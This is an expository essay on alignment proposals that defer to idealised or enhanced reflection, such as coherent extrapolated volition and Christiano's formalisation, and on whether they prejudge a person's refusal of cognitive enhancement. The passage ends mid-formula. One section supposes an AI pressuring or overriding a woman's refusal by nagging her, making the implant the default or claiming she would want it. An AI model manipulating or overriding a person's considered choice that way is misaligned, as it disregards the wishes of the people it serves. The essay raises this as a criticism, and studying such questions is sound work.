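# AI-assisted reflection in alignment proposals and the refusal of human enhancement

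## What are these schemes, and why might they prejudge a refusal of enhancement?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. Some proposals in the field aim the AI at what people would judge after much better reflection, rather than at their present wishes. They approximate that reflection by giving a person, or a computer model of a person, a great deal of help, such as more information, more time, copies of herself to consult, and advice from AI systems. This help creates a difficulty when the choice is whether to accept human enhancement, meaning an increase in a person's capacities beyond what is usual for her or for humans. Some people refuse enhancement, and if a version of them with greater capacities judges that refusal, the scheme may have settled the question in advance.

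### Why an AI should not simply obey

Common training methods start from people's current preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people rate a model's outputs, and training steers the model towards the kind they rated highly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that such methods assume a reward or utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, represents human preferences well enough for an AI to optimise it.

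But preferences often rest on mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's view, a helper who knows this would not help Fred by giving him box A. Other preferences look bad even when the person has the facts right. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad say it is far from obvious that human preferences are the right target for AI at all, citing sociopaths and sadists.

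An AI that departs from what people ask for needs a standard, or it will impose its programmers' wishes or its own. Yudkowsky saw this danger. He wrote that someone helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, since people predict one another badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky did not extend this rule to a very powerful AI. A genie that explained to Fred why his wish was dangerous, then granted it because he insisted, would still not have helped him.

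Yudkowsky and others settled on the standard of idealised judgment, which is what a person would judge under better conditions, such as more knowledge, time or ability. Philosophers had already used the idea to explain what is good for someone. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), described a traveller named Lonnie who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete knowledge of Lonnie's body and situation and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. Lonnie-Plus reports what he would want to want if he were back in Lonnie's place, rather than what he wants for himself, and his answer is plenty of clear fluids. According to Loeb (1995), theories of this kind are attractive because of two intuitions, that a person's good must have some link to what moves her and that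 the wants she would have when fully informed improve on the ones she has in ignorance.

Lonnie-Plus has unlimited powers, but the example hardly uses them, because it depends only on one fact about dehydration that a pharmacist could have supplied.

Idealised judgment has further attractions for guiding an AI that might shape the whole future. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* asks what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and told it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Present-day opinions might look no better if they were fixed in place for a million years. The article also raises the hope that people who disagree about values could agree on a procedure for settling their disagreement, as two physicists who disagree about the electron's mass can agree to measure it by experiment. For that to work, the procedure must not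 favour one side from the start.

### Three ways to approximate better reflection

The general strategy is called indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, instead of writing them down. Yudkowsky's version, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), would have an AI follow what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together. Three families of proposal differ in who does the thinking.

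- **Simulated deliberation** defines the right answer as whatever a modelled person would conclude after thinking in a hypothetical environment, perhaps with vast time and computing power. Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set out a precise version, while saying that he did not think it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.
- **Iterated amplification** trains an AI to imitate a person who has copies of the current AI to help her, and then repeats the step with the new AI as the helper. The human stays as she was, and the help around her grows more capable with each round.
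- **Assisted long reflection** would give living people an extended period in which to settle major questions about values before anyone takes irreversible steps. AI systems would supply them with information, arguments and advice along the way.

All of these schemes are forms of amplified reflection. They approximate idealised judgment by giving someone assistance, meaning anything added to her unaided thinking. The deliberator is the person, copy or simulation who makes the judgment with that assistance. The verdict is what the scheme outputs as her considered judgment.

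### Ruth's refusal

Suppose doctors offer Ruth, a healthy adult, a safe, effective brain implant that would raise her memory and reasoning well above what any unaided human has managed, and she refuses it. The implant counts as an enhancement under the working definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), which covers biomedical interventions that improve human functioning beyond what health requires.

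Ruth has three reasons for refusing the implant. She believes it is dangerous, she values living within ordinary human limits, and she wants to remain able to share her life with her husband, her sister, and friends of thirty years, none of whom have an implant. These reasons are independent, so she could lose one and still refuse because of the other two.

Ruth's belief about the danger is false, as Fred's belief about his boxes was. If she weighs evidence in the ordinary way, she will drop it after seeing the trial results and questioning the surgeons and some long-term users. She needs no extra intelligence to do this. Yudkowsky called this a short-distance extrapolation, one that the person would readily agree with on hearing it explained. If danger were her only objection, an AI could be fairly confident that an informed Ruth would accept the implant, and it could check by informing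 her.

A person's attachment to ordinary limits is harder to correct. The philosopher Nicholas Agar rejects radical enhancement, including lives of a thousand years and intellects a thousand times faster than any human's, but he does not doubt its instrumental value, according to a review of his book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. So a person can refuse enhancement without underrating what she would gain. *Enhancement and the conservative bias* (Davies, 2017) reports that Agar objects partly because such enhancement would change people's outlook and so alienate them from what they now value. Agar thinks they should avoid this even if the enhanced life offered new and objectively better sources of value.

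Part of that argument is a prediction, and Davies doubts that the change of outlook would be as severe as Agar expects. Evidence could change Ruth's mind on this point. It could also persuade her of a reply that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records from critics of such views, that enhanced people would still be vulnerable and social, and that human vulnerability has been shrinking throughout history anyway. This is a good answer to someone who fears that the implant will abolish vulnerability, but Ruth might accept all of it and still prefer to keep the limits she has.

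Facts also bear on Ruth's wish to share her life with unenhanced people. She may fear that her sister's conversation would come to seem slow or that her friends would feel left behind, and experience with implants might show that these fears are exaggerated. In *Transhumanist Values*, a defence of using technology to go beyond human biological limits, Nick Bostrom (2003) argues that everyone should have the opportunity to be enhanced, partly out of solidarity. That would ease Ruth's difficulty only if the people she loves took up the offer. If they did not, and the evidence showed that people with implants and their families do grow somewhat apart, she would have to decide whether a better memory was worth that distance, which trial data could not settle.

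It is unclear, then, what could show that Ruth's attachment to limits, or her wish for a shared life, is a mistake. A conflict with her own standards might. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve, supposedly to protect other people but really out of hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, so his decision violates his own standards. Ruth has no such conflict, because she doesn't wish to care less about her limits or her friends. Someone might point out that she wears glasses and drinks coffee, and ask where her limits lie. But an inconsistency would show only that something has to change, and she could give up coffee rather than her attachment to limits.

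There remains the test that amplified reflection offers: would Ruth still hold these values if she thought much better than she does?

### How the answer may be settled in advance

For Ruth, that test has an awkward structure:

1. To find out whether her refusal should stand, the scheme consults a Ruth who thinks much better than the actual one.
2. Much better thinking is what the implant offered, and Ruth declined it.
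3. The scheme therefore hands the decision to someone who already has what Ruth refused.
4. It then presents that person's answer as Ruth's own.

The last step relies on the enhancement presupposition, the assumption that an enhanced version of a person has the authority to speak for her. Ruth never granted that authority, and her refusal gives some reason to think she would withhold it. The problem remains even if the enhanced Ruth upholds the refusal, perhaps with better arguments than Ruth has, because the decision would still have passed from Ruth to her enhanced version.

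How much a scheme relies on the presupposition depends on what assistance it uses and on when help with thinking counts as enhancement. Yudkowsky comes close to stating the presupposition outright in his account of CEV. He used the phrase "thought faster" to cover thinking smarter too, including with more computing power or more neurons. Asked how the extrapolation would work, he described the ideal result as what would happen after a set of "upgrades" to a person's mind, such as inserting new knowledge, having her sit and think for a year, and letting her grow up for another fifty years. Ruth might welcome a year of thought, but more neurons are very close to what she turned down.

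Railton noticed a related problem in his own account. He wrote in a footnote that giving someone the information and capacities that idealisation requires may disturb that person's psychology and so alter the interests one set out to measure. He called for caution but did not regard this as grounds for scepticism, since merely asking people about their preferences can also shift them. The disturbance hardly matters in Lonnie's case, because Lonnie-Plus would have to change a great deal before he stopped caring about an upset stomach. Ruth's values, however, concern the capacities that idealisation alters. After years with a vastly better memory, she may no longer feel drawn to ordinary limits, and it would be hard to tell from her answer whether she had recognised a mistake in her earlier values or had only stopped holding them.

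Defenders of the enhanced judge can reply that Ruth may be wrong about her own values in a way she cannot detect. Bostrom makes this argument using David Lewis's theory that a person's values are exactly the things she would want to want if she were perfectly acquainted with them and thinking as clearly as possible. Ruth might then already hold some of the values found in lives beyond present human capacities, although she lacks the faculties to appreciate them. If so, deferring to her present refusal would be like giving Fred box A. Bostrom has since acknowledged, in a reply to Agar published in IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, that Lewis's theory faces well-known challenges. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, objects that people cannot endorse values that strike them as alien, and that unknowns cannot serve as reasons. Ruth could similarly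 say that if she cannot understand why her enhanced self wants the implant, she has been given no reason to want it.

Simulating an enhanced Ruth does not require operating on her, as a proponent might point out, but an AI that follows the scheme would act on the simulation's answer and might override her. Yudkowsky's list of things about the far future that could horrify people today includes the possibility that everyone will be "uploaded whether they like it or not", meaning that their minds will be transferred to computers. As a safeguard, he suggested that distant and barely comprehensible future selves should have much more power to forbid than to prescribe, but later in the same essay he decided that this rule might not belong in the AI's starting design.

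Without using force, the AI might still discourage Ruth from refusing the implant. It could raise the subject at every medical appointment, make the implant the default, or tell her that she would want it if she thought clearly, a claim she would find hard to dispute with an AI far more capable than she is. Or it might honour her refusal because the verdict upheld it. At first, Ruth would notice no difference between this and an AI that honoured her refusal because she said no. But the AI would respect her refusal only as long as the verdict stood, and a later run of the scheme, with a more capable deliberator, could reverse the verdict even if nothing about Ruth had changed.

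## When does help with thinking count as enhancing the thinker?

The enhancement presupposition matters only if a scheme's help enhances the deliberator. If the help is ordinary, such as a file of trial results, the person consulted is still Ruth, but better informed. Writers on medicine, the mind and knowledge have tried to distinguish helping a person from changing her, and they draw the line in different places.

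### Rival definitions

Bioethicists usually define enhancement as a biomedical intervention that improves functioning beyond what health requires, the definition already applied to Ruth's implant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes enhancement depend on how people use a technology. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races. The implant would likewise be treatment for a patient with a failing memory if it only restored what he had lost. The word "biomedical" excludes notebooks, advisers and AI software, however much they help. That exclusion is a convention about what bioethicists study, and it gives no reason to think that outside help changes people less.

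Other writers define enhancement relative to what people of the same age and sex can normally do. On this account, anything that takes someone to the top of her own potential is a mild enhancement, and anything that takes her beyond the human range is a greater one. Athletic training counts, so a year of hard study presumably does too. Ruth's implant is easy to classify on this account, but vaccines are harder, because they can raise resistance to disease above the normal level and yet nearly everyone regards them as proper medicine.

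The welfarist account refers to neither health nor normality. *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?* (Earp, Sandberg and colleagues, 2014) defines enhancement as any change in a person's biology or psychology that raises her chances of a good life in her circumstances. Weakening a capacity can therefore enhance someone, as when a drug dulls a soldier's memories of war, and strengthening one may not. Whether the implant would enhance Ruth depends on whether she would live better with it, which she and her doctors dispute. A scheme that used this definition could not classify the implant before asking whether Ruth should accept it, because the classification would nearly settle whether she should. The account's defenders do allow justice or other people's well-being to count against an enhancement. *Well-being and enhancement* (Hirsch, 2025) concludes that the account is more useful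 as a source of reasons for and against interventions than as a definition, and that its defenders have not explained well-being carefully enough.

Bostrom and Anders Sandberg have defined cognitive enhancement much more broadly, as amplifying or extending the mind's core capacities by improving internal or external systems for processing information. Education is an enhancement under this definition.

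| Definition | Notebook | Team of advisers | AI assistant | Brain implant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond treatment | No, not biomedical | No, not biomedical | No, not biomedical | Yes, if she is healthy |
| Beyond species-typical functioning | No, most people can use one | Only if the team's abilities count as hers | Only if the software's abilities count as hers | Yes, if it takes her above the human range |
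| Welfarist | Only if using it changes her psychology and improves her prospects | Same as for the notebook | Same as for the notebook | Only if it improves her prospects |
| Bostrom and Sandberg | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |

The definitions disagree most about the AI assistant, the case that matters most for amplified reflection. Ruth might outperform every unaided human when she uses a capable assistant, but still be able to do no more than before without it. Whether the assistant enhances her depends on whether its capacities count as hers.

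### When a tool might be part of a mind

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that a person's tools can be part of her mind. They imagined three people who have to judge whether shapes on a screen will fit into sockets. The first rotates the shapes in her head, the second can press a button that rotates them on the screen, and the third has a neural implant that rotates them as fast as the computer would. They argued that if rotating a shape with the implant counts as thinking, so does rotating it with the button, because the computation has the same structure and only its location differs. Tetris players are in the second person's position. They often rotate pieces on the screen to find out whether they will fit. This takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, compared with about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a piece mentally.

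Clark and Chalmers then extended the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory, because the written entry guides his actions as her memory guides hers. They listed four features that make the case persuasive: Otto rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information, he accepts it automatically, and he consciously endorsed it in the past. They were unsure whether the fourth was necessary. They also thought that another person could serve the same function as the notebook, for instance in an unusually interdependent couple.

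An advocate of the implant could use this argument against Ruth. If her mind already includes her diary, and perhaps some of her husband's memory, the implant would just add another component, this one inside her skull. But the argument also implies that someone could alter Ruth's mind without touching her, by surrounding her with systems she came to rely on as Otto relies on his notebook. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person.

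"The Extended Mind" argues that a notebook can be part of the mind of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on it to remember things. Even if that is right, a tool can be part of someone's mind without enhancing him. The notebook gives Otto nothing that Inga, who relies on her own memory, lacks. To show that an AI assistant enhances its user, one would have to show that it is part of her thinking and also that it takes her beyond what people can usually do.

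Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reject the first step. They argue that Otto's notebook can work closely with his memory without being part of it, just as a nerve works closely with the muscle it controls. They think a process is cognitive because of its own nature. It must involve content whose meaning, unlike that of written words, does not come from social convention, and they read the evidence as showing that such processes occur in brains and do not extend into the outside world. Their view supports a sharp line at the skull less than it may seem to, since an electronic chip would not become cognitive merely by being inside the skull.

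Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against the charge that it rests on this fallacy and the complaint that it lacks a criterion for what is cognitive. Adams and Maher (a different Adams), in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument for the extended mind is fallacious, but they would let cognition spread only across a system that, as a whole, takes responsibility for what it means. Otto's notebook might not meet that condition. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a later group of theorists who think a tool can extend the mind by complementing the brain, even if it doesn't do the same job as any part of the brain. On their view, a tool can be part of someone's thinking to a greater or lesser degree.

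An AI assistant does not fit Otto's case well. Otto relies on his notebook without checking it, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should check a language model's output, so a person who uses the model well is consulting it rather than extending her mind with it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) is more open to the idea that a system someone repeatedly uses to develop her ideas may take part in her thinking. The system need not understand anything to do so, just as a diagram can help someone construct a proof without understanding it. Clark has since argued, in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), that building such hybrid thinking systems is basic human nature. But judged by the four features, Ruth's assistant would seem to become part of her mind to the extent that she stopped checking it, which would also make it harder for her to notice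 if it misled her.

*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts the extended mind, which belongs to one person, with distributed cognition, in which the work of thinking is spread over people, tools and established practices. If forty specialist advisers each handle part of a question and Ruth approves the result, the thinker may be the group. Its answer would then be the judgment of a committee that Ruth chairs, not the judgment of an enhanced Ruth.

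### Agar's line and a way around it

Agar, whose doubts about radical enhancement resemble Ruth's, accepts some moderate enhancement. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, reports that Agar defines moderate enhancement as improving significant abilities to levels within or just beyond what is currently possible for humans, and radical enhancement as improving them to levels far beyond it. Agar does not say exactly where "just beyond" becomes "far beyond", but the distinction is still useful because some cases, such as a life of a thousand years, are clearly radical.

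Two of Agar's arguments apply directly to deliberators. The first is that if radically enhanced scientists produced better theories, unenhanced scientists might have to accept them on authority without being able to understand them. The second builds on his worry about alienation from present values. If a radically enhanced person came to find her earlier life boring, Agar thinks, the break would threaten her identity. He adds that people should use the values they have now, not those they would acquire through enhancement, to decide whether to become enhanced. Amplified reflection, at least in its stronger forms, does the reverse and defers to the values people would acquire through enhancement.

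Brennan accepts much of this but argues that Agar has shown only that a sudden radical change is dangerous. Suppose each generation makes a moderate improvement, lives with it, and then decides whether to make another. After many generations, people would have abilities that are radical by today's standards, though nobody would have gone through a radical change. Brennan says that if the next available step were radical, people should not take it.

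The reply is of limited use to someone who wants to improve a deliberator by small steps, each of which she accepts before the next, because Brennan requires the enhancing effects on any one person to be moderate compared with her own baseline. For larger changes, this means intervening before birth or in early childhood, before she has formed settled values. Ruth is an adult with decades of settled values, and if she took fifty moderate steps in a row, the total would be far from her baseline and Agar's worry would return. Brennan makes an exception for adults who ask for radical enhancement to catch up with an enhanced society, after a full consent process, and compares their decision to voluntary euthanasia. This exception doesn't cover Ruth, who has not asked. Brennan also concedes that people who reject all enhancement, as the Amish avoid much modern technology, would be worse off in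 the ways Agar describes, but does not treat this as a reason for everyone else to stop.

### Autonomy and authenticity

Besides distance from the human norm, a loss of intellectual autonomy could make a judgment stop being Ruth's. Intellectual autonomy is roughly a person's capacity to direct her own thinking. In *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement*, Carter (2017) asks when relying on a drug or device makes a person lose it. Complete independence would be a poor ideal, since someone who never relied on anyone else would know very little. Carter's central example is Mr Truetemp, a character invented by the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Truetemp has a thermometer in his head without knowing it and keeps finding himself with correct beliefs about the temperature. The beliefs are reliable, but he deserves no credit for them.

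According to Carter, Truetemp lacks cognitive integration. A resource is integrated when it is available to a person much as her own faculties are, she trusts it by default, and she understands enough about it to appreciate that it is reliable. Truetemp fails the last condition, but he could meet it by learning about the thermometer and checking it against other evidence. Carter also discusses a society, imagined by Michael Lynch, in which everyone gets information from the internet through a neural implant. These people know about their implants, but they have neglected their other ways of finding things out so badly that they can check whether the implants are reliable only by consulting the implants.

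Carter concludes that poor integration, not enhancement itself, threatens autonomy. An anti-anxiety drug is a treatment, yet it can cause memory loss that the patient does not recognise. A healthy person who takes a stimulant, learns how it affects her and monitors the results may stay in charge of her thinking. If this is right, Ruth could accept the implant and remain intellectually autonomous. But she never objected that the implant would take away her self-direction.

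The conditions also conflict slightly, because Ruth has to trust the resource by default and still be able to tell when it goes wrong. People manage this with their eyesight, which they trust until they drive into fog. With an AI far more capable than she is, Ruth would need some independent way to recognise when it is wrong.

A related debate asks whether enhancement makes a person inauthentic. For a long time, it centered on the nature of the "true self". Essentialists think each person has a stable core to discover, so altering it looks like a loss of authenticity. Existentialists think people create themselves through their choices, so a freely chosen enhancement can be authentic. Neither theory is likely to settle an argument about enhancement, because opponents of enhancement tend to find essentialism more natural, while supporters tend to find existentialism more natural.

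Some philosophers have therefore asked whether particular attitudes are authentic. Felicitas Kraemer, whose work Carter discusses, holds that an emotion is authentic if the person feels it to be her own, even if a drug produced it. Carter doubts that people can tell whether an emotion is their own. In experiments by George Newman and colleagues, people tended to assume that the true self is good, so they may be too ready to accept a pleasant induced emotion as theirs. David Wasserman and Matthew Liao proposed conditions that rely less on feeling. On their account, an authentic emotion typically changes when the facts change, leaves room for other emotions, and is proportionate to its object. It also does not leave the person feeling estranged from her earlier self, unless she deliberately sought the change.

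Similar conditions work for beliefs. A belief is authentic if the person would give it up when she met good reasons against it, and if her confidence in it follows the evidence. A belief acquired through brainwashing fails these conditions, but one retained with the help of a memory drug can meet them. Suppose that Ruth comes to believe, after some form of help, that people with implants stay close to their families. We can ask whether she would change her mind if a good study showed the opposite. That question applies less well to her attachment to ordinary limits, but the condition about estrangement does apply. If she lost the attachment and felt estranged from the woman who had it, she could not reply that she had sought the change, because she had refused it.

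### Five tests

These debates yield five tests for any form of assistance.

1. Removal: take the help away and give the person a new problem of the same kind. If the gain vanishes, the help was doing the work. If the gain remains, the help has changed her.
2. Integration: find out whether she has the help whenever she needs it, relies on it by default, and knows enough about it to vouch for its reliability. If all three hold, it is part of how she thinks. Otherwise she is consulting it.
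3. Comprehension: set out the reasons for the result, step by step, for the person as she was before the help, and give her as much time as she could reasonably spend. If she cannot follow and check them, the help has taken the judgment beyond her. It does not matter whether she could have discovered them.
4. Value change: compare what she wants for its own sake before and after. If the help caused a difference, it has altered her ends as well as her means.
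5. Consent: take each of a refuser's reasons for declining an implant and see whether it also counts against this help. If any of them does, her refusal covers the help, whatever anyone calls it.

Suppose Ruth gets one of two kinds of help in thinking about her refusal. In the first case, she has a year of paid leave and a good library. In the second, surgeons fit a device that makes her brain run ten times as fast, and they can switch it off. If she can read ten times as fast too, she will do a year's thinking in a little over five weeks. She does the same amount of thinking in both cases and might even reach the same conclusion.

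By the removal test, the library surprisingly changed Ruth more as a thinker than the device did. When she returns the books, she keeps most of what she learned and can use it on new questions. She slows down as soon as the surgeons switch off the device, though she keeps what she learned while it was on. If the surgeons had instead made her faster by growing extra neurons, they would have nothing to switch off and the result would be reversed. The test is also weaker when a gain vanishes than when it lasts. As Clark and Chalmers observed, a person's performance would fall if someone removed part of her brain, so a gain that vanishes need not have come from outside her.

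The books are not integrated into Ruth's thinking. She picks one up, argues with it and puts it down, and only what she remembers becomes part of how she thinks. The faster brain is at work whenever she thinks, so she could hardly avoid relying on it. At first, though, she would be in something like Truetemp's position, because she would have no record showing whether her fast conclusions were as good as her slow ones. She could build one by checking them against each other for a few weeks.

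Both kinds of help pass the comprehension test, at least at this speed. Before her leave, Ruth could have followed anything she later concluded by reading the same books. She could also follow five weeks of accelerated thought, because it amounts to a year of ordinary thought. If a brain ran a thousand times as fast for ten years, she could not retrace its ten thousand years of thought, but she might still follow the conclusion if it had a short justification. Greater speed makes a result hard to follow only when the reasons are too long or complicated, whereas greater intelligence might produce reasons that she could not grasp at any length.

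Both reading and faster thinking could change Ruth's values. A year of reading memoirs by monks, mountaineers and implant users might well change what she wants for its own sake, and many people read partly in the hope that it will. Faster thinking gives her no new reason to want anything different. But a five-second pause in her sister's conversation would feel like fifty seconds, and after some weeks Ruth might care less for her sister's company. The memoirs would change her by showing her things she could weigh and reject, while boredom would just weaken her attachment to her sister.

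The two cases differ most clearly on consent. None of Ruth's three reasons for refusing the implant applies to a year in the library, which is safe, keeps her within ordinary human limits, and lets her spend her evenings with her husband. All three apply to the faster brain, although she might stop worrying about danger after seeing the trial results. But the result depends on why a person refuses. Someone who objects only to having a device in her body could welcome advice from an AI that reasons far beyond her. A person who wants to work out her own answers might turn that advice down, yet object less to a drug that helped her concentrate.

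The tests give conflicting answers. By the removal test, the library changed Ruth and the device only helped her, while the integration and consent tests give the opposite result. An AI assistant could produce another mixture of results if its help vanished when she logged off and left her with a conclusion she could not follow. None of the definitions includes a rule for weighing these results, and counting them would make little sense because the tests address different worries. Someone who fears becoming dependent on a machine has good reason to care about removal, while someone who has refused an implant has more reason to care about consent. The designer of a scheme could therefore deny that it enhances Ruth, and Ruth could insist that it does, while they agreed about everything it does to her. Even if she gave up the word "enhancement", she could still object that the scheme relies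 on something she turned down.

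## What becomes of the deliberator when she is extrapolated or simulated?

CEV and Christiano's 2012 proposal both put Ruth's question to a hypothetical version of her, but they differ in who decides how she changes. In CEV, the programmers choose the changes when they define what counts as her wish. In Christiano's proposal, the programmers give a modelled Ruth an immensely powerful computer and a very long time, and she decides how to use them, including whether to improve herself.

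### The clauses of coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky used "volition" for what a person would want after extrapolation, and "dynamic" for the procedure that infers it from a model of her mind. He warned that a procedure's name guarantees nothing, since someone could give the same name to a procedure that replaces a person with a potted plant and reads meaning into the waving of its leaves. The quality of a dynamic depends on the changes it makes to the modelled person, and the first four clauses of CEV's definition list those changes.

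"Knew more" is the mildest change. The extrapolated Fred knows where the diamond is, and the extrapolated Ruth knows the trial results. Ruth would not object, and an AI could make the same change to the real Ruth by telling her the results.

"Thought faster" starts just as modestly. Yudkowsky imagined someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week to think, she would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Ruth could take another week herself. But the phrase also covers added neurons and computing power, so it includes what the surgeons offered her, and it sets no boundary between extra time and extra capacity.

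The clause "were more the people we wished we were" applies a person's own standards to her. In Fred's case it removed a hatred he hoped to outgrow. It can also settle questions that seem to have little to do with character. Someone unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City might, if he were nicer, predictably move to Australia. The clause ought to favour Ruth, who might wish she were more patient with her sister but doesn't wish to stop caring about ordinary limits. Whether it does depends on whether the dynamic applies her wishes before or after it makes her smarter.

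Yudkowsky's phrase "had grown up farther together" includes other people in the extrapolation, because he did not want to extrapolate the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. The dynamic would therefore extrapolate Ruth's husband, sister and friends along with her. They would think faster too, so she would never grow distant from them as she fears. This makes the extrapolated Ruth a poor guide to whether that distance would develop, because Ruth's actual sister has no implant. To advise the actual Ruth, whose friends are all unenhanced, she would have to set aside her own life among enhanced people, much as Lonnie-Plus sets aside his own wants to advise Lonnie.

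The remaining clauses govern how the dynamic combines and revises its results. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, it should leave options open and wait for their decision. Where wishes conflict, it weighs their strength as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong and consistent preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, confused one held by 60%. The dynamic should be able to rewrite or replace itself. It should also extrapolate people "as we wish that extrapolated", which means counting only the desires and parts of a person's character that she would want counted.

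Ruth's objection seems to fit under that last clause. She could ask the AI to give her model more information and a year to think, but no extra neurons. Yudkowsky wrote the clause about desires, and his example is whether Fred would want a particular desire included, but it could be extended to upgrades. He also intended CEV to replace itself with something else or shut down if extrapolation showed that people would not want the AI to act on their extrapolated volitions. Even a prediction that people would not want a machine without a soul to predict them would make the attempt fail harmlessly.

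The way out depends mainly on what the extrapolated people think, which is a problem for Ruth. If she objects to the upgrades but her upgraded model doesn't, the system won't find her objection in the extrapolation. Yudkowsky added that the rules would change if people screamed now, as well as if they would predictably scream later, so her actual protest would count for something, but he did not say how much.

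### Measuring how far the extrapolation has gone

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of an extrapolation, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace. Spread is unpredictability. If someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute, her volition is spread out. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would turn down a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain her volition to her as she is now. At short distance she would readily agree with the explanation, as in the case of Ruth's mistake about the danger. At medium distance she would find the conclusion obvious, but only after long education and argument. At long distance she would find it incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous.

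Ruth's wish to share her life with unenhanced people has a lot of spread, because what she would want depends on choices her sister and friends have not made. She might well take an implant if they all did next year, and probably wouldn't if none did, so CEV should leave the question open.

Her attachment to ordinary limits is harder to place. Suppose the dynamic predicts that she would lose it. The distance is medium if a year of talking to philosophers and implant users would be enough, and she would then find her old view plainly mistaken. The distance is long if only a Ruth with many more neurons would lose it, for reasons the present Ruth cannot follow. The measure therefore separates two cases that the clause "thought faster" does not clearly distinguish. But it does not cover a third, in which Ruth could understand exactly why her enhanced self stopped caring about limits (she got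 used to living without them) and still see no reason to do the same. She would comprehend that outcome, but no amount of education would make it look right to her.

Regret does not settle the matter either. In one explanation of Fred's mistake, Yudkowsky said that Fred would regret choosing box A but would be satisfied after choosing box B. Ruth may be satisfied either way, glad of the implant if she gets it and glad to have kept her limits if she doesn't. If so, each choice leads to a person who approves of it, so her volition is the opposite of muddled but offers no guidance.

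Distance also depends on what people are used to. Fred wants to be free of hatred, and Yudkowsky suggested that if people routinely modified themselves, they would see the regret Fred would feel after such a change as no different from his regret on learning where the diamond was, so it would count as short-distance. By the same reasoning, Ruth's refusal would look more and more like a simple mistake as implants became common, even though she had learned nothing new about them and her values were the same.

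In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and someone asks what code his volition would write for one. He would need years of education, and perhaps more intelligence, before he could answer. Different possible Freds would write different programs, and Yudkowsky doubted whether the present Fred would recognise any of them. Yet he thought the present Fred already had wishes that applied. Fred doesn't know what a paperclip is, but he would not want an AI to fill the solar system with them. Similarly, Ruth can't imagine the inner life of a person with a vastly better memory, but she may already have a wish that applies to it.

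### A deliberator who may not exist even as a model

CEV might never produce an extrapolated Ruth. Yudkowsky described the target in terms of detailed changes to individual minds, but he expected an AI to approximate the result for humanity as a whole. The AI might conclude with 99% confidence that, in a perfect extrapolation, between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition, without predicting what any one of them would say. One reason to approximate is that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. Yudkowsky worried that forbidding such simulations could bias the results, and he left the problem open.

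Ruth's refusal would then enter the calculation as part of a statistic about people like her. A scheme that extrapolated each person separately, and let each person's volition govern only her own life, would suit Ruth better. Yudkowsky rejected this scheme as a starting point because it could not be undone. Humanity acting together could later hand control to individuals, but separate individuals could not redesign the rules between them. When a questioner objected that he wanted power only over himself, Yudkowsky replied that this too would build a particular structure into the world from the start.

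He also considered that the extrapolated majority might require any mind below a certain level to grow. A six-year-old, for example, would have to become an eighteen-year-old before choosing where to go next. He was thinking of children, including infants, and of people with severe impairments. But a majority that had extrapolated itself well past ordinary adulthood might set the required level above Ruth's, and nothing in CEV's definition prevents this.

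Yudkowsky did not think any of this would make Ruth wrong. He wrote that CEV would have no moral authority and that he would not be obliged to change his own opinions to match it. *On the limits of idealized values* similarly holds that hypothetical selves cannot tell a person what to value unless she lets them. For Yudkowsky, then, the enhancement presupposition settles whose wishes the AI carries out, not who is right, and Ruth could keep her opinion while the AI acted on someone else's. He hoped that people's direct votes would replace this arrangement once they were knowledgeable, wise and smart enough that their decisions no longer clashed with their volitions. If becoming smart enough took an implant, those who refused one would wait longest for a direct vote.

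### Christiano's formalisation

A programmer could not write CEV down as it stands, because phrases such as "thought faster" have no exact meaning. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* shows what is missing. Let U(w) be how good a person would judge a possible world w to be after idealised reflection. An AI that serves her should choose the action a that maximises

E[U(w) | do(a)],

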